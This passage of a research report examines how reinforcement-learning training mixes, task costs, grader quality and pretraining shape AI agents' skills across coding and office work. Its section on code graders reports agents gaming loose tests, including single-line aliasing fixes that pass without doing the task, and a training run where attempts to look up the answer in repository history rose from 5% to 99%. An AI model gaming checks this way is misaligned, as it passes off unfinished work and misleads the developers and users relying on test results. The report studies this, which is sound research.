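A better test is to look for tasks that are easy to verify but that AI has been slow to master. Cryptography is an extreme case. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that internet security depends on problems whose solutions take a split second to check but are practically impossible to find. Wei's condition that a task be "possible to solve" excludes these problems, but it also makes his prediction hard to refute, because any unsolved task might be impossible. A task is useful for training only if the current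 model sometimes solves it, because the model learns nothing when every attempt fails, even with a perfect grader.

Agents can score poorly even on tasks that are easy to check. Coding agents lost many points on the Chinese office exam described earlier, although a program checks every criterion. DeepSeek designed its general-agent tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, to be hard to solve and easy to verify. On a sample of 50, the model that DeepSeek used to create the tasks solved 12%, and the best closed model solved 62%. Scores can also vary a lot within one automatically graded benchmark. On a test of customer service, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 96.2% on telecoms, 81.1% on retail and 63.8% on airlines. Xiaomi's model scored similarly, at 95.3%, 79.5% and 66.0%.

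These results are consistent with Wei's claim about training, because the models may have had little practice at those tasks, as with DeepSeek's model and the customer-service test. But they do show that agents don't become good at a task just because it is easy to check. Developers also have to choose to train on it, and their choice depends on archives, costs and customers.

Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, points out that a computer can check whether a program meets a list of requirements, but a person has to decide what goes on the list. Two people would probably write different tests for the same system. A task can therefore look easy to verify because its tests check only the parts that are easy to check.

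### What a task costs

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a training task costs $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. Replicas of websites cost about $20,000 each, according to Kourabi and Patel, who report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service. Exclusive rights make a deal four to five times as expensive.

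A replica's cost per task depends on how many tasks share it. Spread over 300 tasks, the $20,000 website adds about $67 to each and the $300,000 copy adds $1,000. A developer can also reuse the replica to train later models. But someone still has to write the 300 tasks, whereas a pipeline that mines GitHub gets its instructions, solutions and tests from work people have already done.

Training on a task also costs money. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate this cost for the startup Mechanize. They assume that one attempt will soon use 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, which is what xAI then charged for Grok 4 output, an attempt costs $7.50. A training run with 64 attempts at the task costs $480, and using the task in five runs costs $2,400.

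The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Attempts at frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, when Erdil and colleagues wrote, and they reached 500,000 by projecting a fivefold increase over the next year. They took the figure of 64 attempts from the training of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents led by researchers at the data company Snowflake, used only eight attempts at a time for a much smaller model. The table applies the Grok 4 price to each case.

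| Tokens per attempt | Attempts per run | Cost of one run | Cost of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 64 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | 64 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | 8 | $60 | $300 |

The price per token is also debatable. Erdil and colleagues use the customer price because a developer could sell the same computing power instead of training with it. That price is reasonable if customers would buy all of the computing power, but too high if some machines would otherwise sit idle.

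Erdil and colleagues use the $2,400 figure to argue that buying a $100 task is a false economy, since a poor task wastes the computing power used on it. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on tasks that software generates. Mechanize sells carefully built tasks, so it would benefit if developers believed this. The prices Barber and Denain heard a few months later were mostly lower, and DeepSeek still generates its tasks with automated pipelines.

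If the estimate is about right, task prices explain less of the concentration on coding than one might expect. With $2,400 of computing added, a $200 task costs $2,600 and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, so a tenfold difference in price becomes a difference of about 70% in total cost. With only $300 of computing, the totals are $500 and $2,300, and the cheaper task has a large advantage. Price should therefore matter most to developers whose models make few or short attempts at each task.

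### Errors in code graders

Programming's advantage of being easy to check is smaller than it looks, because the tests that come with a pull request are often a poor way to grade a model's answers. The programmer who wrote them already had the fix and mainly wanted to keep the same fault from returning, not to catch every plausible wrong answer from a model.

Liu and colleagues audited 21,099 tasks from three public collections. They ran the usual check, that tests fail before the gold patch and pass after it, and 17,861 tasks passed. Then they gave an agent each task's issue, tests and gold patch, and had it write plausible but wrong fixes and run the tests on them. In 5,351 of these tasks, or 30%, a wrong fix passed all the tests.

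In its account of the audit, Snowflake gives the example of an issue that calls for renaming EnumMeta to EnumType to match a new version of Python. The tests check only that the name EnumType exists, so a single line that makes it a second name for EnumMeta passes all 20 tests without renaming anything.

A language model classified the fixes as right or wrong, so the 30% figure is uncertain. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the loose graders affected training. They trained one copy of a small model on 4,889 of the tasks with the original tests, and another on the same tasks with stricter tests. After 200 updates, the copy trained with stricter tests solved 59.1% of problems on SWE-bench Verified. The other copy reached at most 55.5% in 350 updates, even though it appeared to master more of its training tasks. Most of the study's comparisons use a single run each, so the exact gap could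 be partly due to chance.

Tests can also be too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from another public collection, SWE-Gym. Two AI models looked for details in the tests that the issue did not require, then wrote fixes that followed the issue but differed in those details. The audit concluded that the tests rejected a correct fix in 1,091 tasks (48%), and both models confirmed this for 963 of them. Training treats a rejected fix as a failure, so the model being trained learns to avoid a good solution. The two audits covered different collections, so their percentages can't be added together.

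The trick of looking up the fix, described earlier, can spread quickly. In one of Snowflake's training runs, the containers still held the project's full history, and the share of attempts that searched it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 updates.

Still, flawed tests can be good enough to learn from. When Liu and colleagues trained their small model on 3,606 public tasks with the original issues and tests, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. Training on a larger set of checked and repaired tasks instead brought it to 65.0%. Coding improved quickly without perfect graders, so office work may not need them either. Checks that are right most of the time and cheap enough to run on thousands of tasks may be enough.

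## How the mix of tasks changes a model's weights

Training on coding and training on legal work change the same weights, so a model's legal skill depends on both. Under some simplifying assumptions, one can calculate how a given mix of tasks affects the model's skill in each domain.

### One step on a mixture

Let w_d be the share of training that goes to domain d, with all the shares adding up to 1. Let J_d be the model's expected score on tasks from that domain. If every attempt scores 0 or 1, J_d is simply the average pass rate. Training on the mixture tries to raise the weighted sum

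J = Σ w_d J_d

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective to train small models on six domains at once. Here w_d is the chance that the next batch of tasks comes from domain d.

The gradient g_d is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's weights. It gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J_d fastest, and its length gives the steepness of the rise. A plain gradient step changes the weights by η Σ w_d g_d, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For a small enough step, the score on a particular domain j changes by approximately

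η Σ w_d ⟨g_d, g_j⟩

The inner product ⟨g_d, g_j⟩ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. It equals the product of the gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the two domains pull the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Domain j therefore gains from its own practice, and it gains from practice in another domain if the cosine is positive and loses if it is negative.

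Suppose 90% of training is coding and 10% is legal work, and both gradients have length 1. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.2, coding gains 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 and legal work gains 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, both in units of η. The table compares these gains with those for other cosines and for an equal split.

| Cosine | Coding gain, 90/10 split | Legal gain, 90/10 split | Gain in each, 50/50 split |
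|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.40 |

The same 90/10 mixture produces a fairly even profile at a cosine of 0.8 and a lopsided one at 0.2. At −0.2, the model gets worse at legal work even though a tenth of its training is legal work. Changing the mixture also matters much more when the cosine is low. Moving to equal shares more than doubles the legal gain at 0.2 but raises it by only a tenth at 0.8, so wide transfer would weaken the strong claim about the training mixture.

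Gradients rarely have equal lengths. If the legal gradient were half as long as the coding gradient and the cosine between them were still 0.2, legal work would gain 0.115, and nearly four-fifths of that would come from the coding tasks.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula covers one small step, but training takes hundreds or thousands, and the gradients change between them. Developers also tend to use optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the change to each weight, so the model doesn't move exactly along the gradient. The inner product is also symmetric, so a step on coding should help legal work as much as an equally weighted step on legal work helps coding. But *When Domains Interact* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, found effects that were asymmetric and depended on the order of training.

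Measured cosines between the gradients of different domains tend to be small. Yang and colleagues found that all of theirs were within about 0.15 of zero, using gradients from the last four layers of the network. Mathematics and coding had negative cosines with nearly every other domain. Yet when they reduced the shares of both in favour of better-aligned domains, scores on mathematics and coding mostly rose slightly. They suggest that training on other domains improved general problem-solving in a way the cosine doesn't capture.

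A cosine near zero can also be an average of large effects that cancel out. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) found that the total interaction between tasks across five domains was close to zero, although individual pairs of domains helped or hindered each other. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that chat and mathematics often conflicted, and that these conflicts varied widely between parts of the network.

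Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, give an example of damage that the first-order formula would not predict. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on code, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing. Its mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. But in a separate run on all four domains together, the cosine between mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero throughout.

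Ding and colleagues attribute this to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If later training moves the weights by δ, the change in the mathematics loss (a measure of error) is g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient of that loss and H is its curvature averaged along the path. Once mathematics training has converged, g is close to zero and the curvature term can account for most of the change. Small weight changes then barely affect the loss, but larger ones can raise it, and some directions raise it more than others. Ding and colleagues picked out the weight changes most likely to be harmful and found that curvature in that direction was 4.5 to 7.4 times as high as in random directions. At two later points in training, however, the curvature had turned negative, so this explanation is incomplete.

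Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of the shares directly. They compared an equal mixture of six domains with a mixture of the same total size that gave mathematics and science a quarter of the tasks each, coding and logic a sixth each, and table reading and program simulation a twelfth each. The average score on the table-reading benchmarks fell from 34.8 to 32.2, as expected after its share was halved. But the simulation average rose from 25.9 to 28.1 after the same cut, and the mathematics and science averages changed by half a point or less despite the extra tasks. The largest change was in logic, which kept its share but fell from 13.0 to 6.3, although one of its two benchmarks varied a lot between runs. At this scale, noise and transfer between domains can outweigh the effect of a moderate change in the mixture.

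### Tasks that produce no gradient

A domain's share of the tasks also overstates its influence if the model can't learn from most of the domain's tasks. The usual version of GRPO calculates each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A group whose attempts all score the same adds nothing to the gradient. A rare success, however, has a large effect on the update. In the earlier example of two successes in eight attempts, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. With one success in 64, the success gets 7.9 and each failure gets −0.13.

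Suppose that each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others. All G attempts in a group pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1−p)^G. The chance that the group is informative, meaning that it contains both a pass and a failure, is therefore

1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
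| 30% or 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% | 72% |

This explains the minimum pass rate of 2 to 3% that Barber and Denain heard from people who build and use training tasks. At a 2% pass rate, most groups of 64 attempts teach the model something, but at 0.1% almost none do. It doesn't explain retiring a task at 70%, since almost every group would still be informative. The likelier reason is that the model has at most 30 percentage points left to gain on that task and would gain more from a harder one.

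A model may be able to solve a task even if it has failed every recorded attempt. If its true pass rate is 2%, there is a 27% chance that 64 attempts will all fail. But the task may also be impossible because of a missing file or a broken grader. One founder wanted to avoid tasks with no successes unless another person had solved them without seeing the answer. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%.

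This favours domains in which the model already succeeds sometimes. If a developer trains on 1,000 coding tasks with a pass rate of 20% and 1,000 legal tasks with a pass rate of 0.1%, with 64 attempts at each task, virtually all the coding groups are informative, but only about 62 of the legal groups are. Coding therefore supplies 94% of the informative groups, even though both domains have the same number of tasks and attempts. In the earlier formula, the legal gradient is short because most of the groups in its average contribute nothing.

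Starting pass rates depend heavily on pretraining and can be too low for this kind of training to begin. Yang and colleagues had to use an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 because the base model produced no correct attempts in several domains.

More attempts per task can help, but they take more computing power. Partial credit can also help, because it can distinguish between two failed attempts. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a model credit for each correct step of a route, even if the model doesn't reach the end. This approach would suit the office exam described earlier, which has dozens of separate criteria per task. However, the model may learn to collect the easy points and never finish the task.

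Some developers automatically choose domains by the size of their advantages, which are largest on average when about half the attempts pass. Yang and colleagues tested a method of this kind, and by about the 60th step roughly half the training was on science. The method's final average scores on two models were 32.1 and 28.5, compared with 31.8 and 29.2 for random selection. Their own method, which also considered how well each domain's gradient aligned with the others, scored 33.9 and 31.3. Selecting tasks only for how much the model can learn from them may therefore concentrate training without making the model better overall. However, the models were small, and the scores differed by only a few points.

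### Combining specialists in one model

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. This is interference, meaning negative transfer within one model. To address it, Xiaomi trains the skills separately and then combines them.

One method starts with a general model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. It trains copies of this model, mostly with reinforcement learning, to specialize in coding, search, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Because each specialist has its own weights, search training can't damage the coding specialist. The general model, now the student, then makes its own attempts at tasks from every domain, with the specialist for each domain as its teacher.

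For every token the student writes, the teacher's signal is log(π_teacher / π_student), the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's. If the teacher gives the token 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the signal is about −1.39, and training makes it less likely. Xiaomi combines this signal with the usual advantage from the attempt's final score. The method is called on-policy distillation because the student learns from its own attempts, not from a fixed collection of the teacher's. It also avoids the problem of uninformative groups, since the teacher's signal can correct individual tokens even when every attempt fails.

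Xiaomi reports the student's scores before and after this process, along with the best teacher's scores. On the five tests marked with an asterisk, no specialist beat the general model, so the best teacher was the student model as it was before this process.

| Test | Before | Best teacher | After | Difference from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
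| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge)\* | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.9 | +0.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science)\* | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 | −0.6 |
| HLE without tools (expert questions)\* | 21.2 | 21.2 | 22.1 | +0.9 |
| Arena-Hard (hard prompts)\* | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 | +4.1 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing)\* | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 | −3.9 |
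| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| Tau2-Bench (telecoms only) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve tests. In software repair, it picked up most of the specialist's advantage and came within 0.8 points of its score. The two largest shortfalls were in creative writing and web search. Creative writing fell 3.9 points below the same model's starting score, which looks like real interference. Web search improved by 2.9 points but remained 6.3 behind the specialist. Interference could explain that gap, or the student may have learned only part of the specialist's ability. To find out which, Xiaomi would have to distil the search specialist alone and see whether the gap remained. Either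 way, the result doesn't fit Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every domain.

Ding and colleagues found losses of a similar size when they trained a model on four domains together without distillation. Compared with separate specialists, the joint model was 4.1 points worse at code, 2.0 at mathematics and 1.2 at question answering, and 0.7 better at creative writing. Each result comes from a single run. In both cases the losses are a few points, much smaller than the gaps described earlier between software repair and long computer tasks. If agents are much worse at office work than at coding, that is probably more because they learned too little office work than because coding practice displaced it.

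### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a model's other abilities decline when it learns a new domain also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with different settings, then tested them on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. As the models learned the new task, scores on the unrelated benchmarks fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, especially after mathematics training, but barely changed with reinforcement learning.

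Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a task usually has many good solutions, and that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does because it trains on the model's own attempts. Fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate examples from another source, which may be very different from anything it would have written.

They measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models' output probabilities match and grows as they differ. The divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It accounted for 96% in a toy experiment where the model only had to tell odd from even in images of digits. Fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the distance matters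 more than the training method.

They then tested whether the benefit came from using the model's own attempts or from also learning from failures. A method that used only the model's successful attempts preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while a method that learned from failures but used outside examples did about as badly as fine-tuning. This suggests that the benefit came from using the model's own attempts. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They add that the examples only need to come approximately from the current model, which would reduce the compute needed to get the benefit.

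There are also theoretical reasons to expect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to differ. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simplified model that fine-tuning only on new examples eventually removes the old behaviour. If a share λ of the examples are old ones, the old behaviour keeps a share λ. Reinforcement learning barely disturbs the old behaviour in the same model, but the analysis assumes that the target of reinforcement learning already includes that behaviour.

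*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) notes that the advantages in GRPO add up to zero within each group, so anything that all the attempts have in common cancels out of the gradient, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps it. Under the paper's assumptions, this cancellation leaves different tasks only weakly connected. That would protect old skills, but it would also mean that practice in one domain gives less immediate help to another. It might also explain why the measured cosines are so small.

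Later evidence is less favourable to reinforcement learning, which still caused a lot of forgetting, though less than fine-tuning did. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests used datasets the model might already have seen in pretraining, or tasks that were too similar. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They compared its average score when tested on each task right after learning it with its average across all five at the end. The average fell from 62.8% to 40.3% with fine-tuning, from 59.3% to 48.5% with GRPO, and from 70.1% to 55.9% with GSPO, a related reinforcement learning method.

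Luo and colleagues also dispute that divergence on the new task is the right measure. Old skills suffer when the model's behaviour changes on old tasks, and a small change on the new task does little to guarantee a small change on old ones unless the tasks are similar. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each comparison included only six models.

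Forgetting of this kind may be fairly easy to reverse. After Ding and colleagues finished all four stages, a short round of extra mathematics training raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, close to its earlier peak. No other domain's score changed by more than 0.6 points.

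## What pretraining data let reinforcement learning build on

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, and the ability to produce the first ones has to come from earlier training, mostly pretraining. If pretraining text covers programming much better than payroll, an agent given equal amounts of reinforcement learning on both could still end up better at programming.

### Early studies of frequency

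Researchers had linked models' accuracy to their pretraining data before reinforcement learning became a main way to train agents. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested open models on simple arithmetic problems and counted how often each number appeared in the training text. The models were much more accurate on problems with common numbers, even though problems with rare numbers were no harder.

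*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that models answered a trivia question more accurately when more pretraining documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. A model retrained without some of these documents did worse on the questions those documents covered. This suggests that seeing the documents improved accuracy, and that models don't do worse on rare facts only because those facts are harder.

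Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in models that connect images and text. Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples of a concept raised accuracy on that concept by about the same number of percentage points.

These studies tested models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on things a model has to remember or recognize, so they don't show how much later training can make up for thin coverage in the pretraining data. The same curve may not hold for a procedure like reconciling invoices, which a model could put together from skills it learned elsewhere.

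### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only does the latter, adding office tasks to the training will help only as far as pretraining has already taught the model about office work.

Much of this debate relies on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1−p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in 0.01%.

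| Attempts (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

The trained model is far better for a user who wants one good answer. But with 256 attempts, the original model nearly always solves both problems, while the trained model rarely solves the second.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each (k = 1), but the originals overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more of the problems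 before reinforcement learning than after it. On the hard competition problems of AIME 2024, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

A model can also reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. The original model had solved 25 such problems in a school-level set, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions had valid reasoning. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

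By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, known as distillation, raised pass@k at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. If their account is right, a developer who wants to teach a model a kind of work it barely knows should start with worked examples and then use reinforcement learning.

However, none of these tests involved an agent taking many steps with tools, and new abilities are harder to distinguish from existing ones in agents. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time and can't recover from mistakes. It will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so pass@256 is only 0.4%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model will complete the task 61% of the time, even though it hasn't learned any new kind of step.

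### Rewards that carry no information

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model already knows, it might work even with bad rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained copies of it with different rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

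| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer to each problem | 27.1 |
| Only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Attempts chosen at random, with a 50% chance each | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly did not improve with spurious rewards and sometimes got worse. Shao and colleagues suspected that the families had learned different behaviors in pretraining.

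One such habit was writing out a solution as Python code without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. Its scores also rose when Shao and colleagues prompted it to write code or rewarded it for doing so, which suggests that the gap didn't arise only because the model used code on easier problems.

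Random rewards don't favour code, so something else must be favouring it. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can usefully move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Clipping can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies even when the rewards are random.

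*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen reproduced none of the problems in a benchmark released after the model. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it.

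Some of the gain on MATH-500 may have come from the model learning to cope with a prompt format during reinforcement learning, rather than getting better at mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that the original Qwen model scored much better without the official chat template, which wraps each question in the format of a conversation.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. According to a review of the debate in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), it reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and calculates that clipping has too small an effect to explain them. Its explanation is that stronger models produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

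### The same training at different points in pretraining

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of pretraining while keeping the model family fixed. They used released intermediate versions, or checkpoints, of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. Each checkpoint got the same 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems, with either correct or random rewards.

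After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning with either correct or random rewards raised scores by only about half a point on average. By the end of pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems without reinforcement learning, but correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, compared with 4.3 for random rewards. Shortly after mid-training began, random rewards added 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%.

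The random-reward result is fragile. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from an 11.8-point loss to the 26.8-point gain, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. Pretraining has a much clearer effect on learning from correct rewards, which is also more relevant to how developers train agents.

A model's score before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to how much it would learn. Two checkpoints both solved 3.5% of the problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A developer whose model scores low on legal tasks would therefore have to try some legal practice to find out whether more would help.

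Different tasks also became trainable at different points in pretraining. At 462 billion tokens, training with correct rewards brought OLMo-2 to 97.5% on questions that required looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. Guessing gets a quarter of the lookup questions right, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to start from. Even so, the result suggests that the same amount of practice can leave a model much better at some tasks than others when pretraining has prepared it for only some of them.

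Mao and colleagues also tested whether the later model did better only because its own attempts were better. They trained the final pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same stored attempts, with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The later checkpoint also gained more when both trained on the earlier one's attempts, so something about its weights made it respond differently to the same training. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this difference might be superficial, such as a better way of choosing among answers the model could already produce.

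### Controlling every stage

Real pretraining data contain so much that researchers can rarely say what a model hasn't seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They trained small models (100 million parameters) on arithmetic word problems and could vary the number of operations in each problem and the subject of its story, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

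In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges of difficulty. On problems like those in pretraining, the model became more likely to succeed on a single attempt but no more likely to succeed at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128), whatever range it practised on. This matches the finding of Yue and colleagues. But practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally before reinforcement learning, raised pass@128 on those problems and on still longer ones, by up to 42%. Practice on problems that were much too hard didn't bring these gains.

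Zhang and colleagues use this result to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Those that found no new abilities mostly tested mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers heavily. Those that found large gains, such as the ProRL study, often used synthetic problems that the original model did badly on. This explanation fits the evidence, but ProRL also continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, unlike the training that Yue and colleagues studied, so the choice of problems may not fully explain the disagreement.

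Another experiment tested how much a model has to know about a setting before reinforcement learning there becomes useful. Zhang and colleagues pretrained the model on one kind of story with problems of up to 20 operations, and on a second kind with only the simplest, two-operation problems. They varied how common the second kind was. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at every difficulty.

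When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skill to it. At 1%, the model could learn even the hardest problems in the new setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining needs to cover the basics of a domain but not its complex tasks, which a model can later learn to build from those basics. This would be encouraging for office work, since the web has plenty of basic explanations of accounting, contracts and spreadsheets.

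It is unclear how the 1% threshold applies to a large model. In this experiment, 1% of pretraining was about 100 million tokens. Xiaomi pretrained MiMo-V2-Flash on 27 trillion tokens, 1% of which is 270 billion. A large model might need 1% of its pretraining data to come from a domain, or it might need only about 100 million tokens, which is 2,700 times less in this case. The experiment's settings also shared the same arithmetic and differed only in wording, whereas legal work and programming differ in much more than vocabulary.

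### Tilting mid-training toward code

Mid-training lets developers depart from the data mixture that the web provides. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, Xiaomi used a general mixture for the first 22 trillion tokens. From 22 to 26 trillion, it increased the share of code and made about 5% of the data synthetic reasoning examples. It kept that mixture as the basis for the last trillion tokens, which taught the model to handle longer inputs.

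Xiaomi used the code-heavy mixture for nearly a fifth of pretraining, which is a lot of text compared with what reinforcement learning could supply. The report doesn't give the share of code in either stage. IQuest Research went from 40% code to 70%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether mid-training is worth the computation it uses by dividing a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. They counted one reinforcement learning problem as equal to about 20,000 tokens of mid-training, because the model has to generate several attempts. For problems as difficult as the practice set, using 80% of the budget for mid-training gave the best single-attempt scores. For harder problems, using 80% for reinforcement learning worked better, and combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

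Mid-training might also explain some of the differences between model families. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama models, after mid-training on structured reasoning data, responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models. If so, results that seem to come from the reinforcement learning algorithm may partly reflect data the developer added during mid-training.

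In *CLI-Gym*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on software engineering helps agents with related work on the command line. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on 48,000 records of agents doing software engineering, on 291 records of agents repairing systems through the terminal, or on both. They then tested the models on Terminal-Bench 1.0, a set of 80 command-line tasks, such as repairing a broken installation. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on a single attempt.

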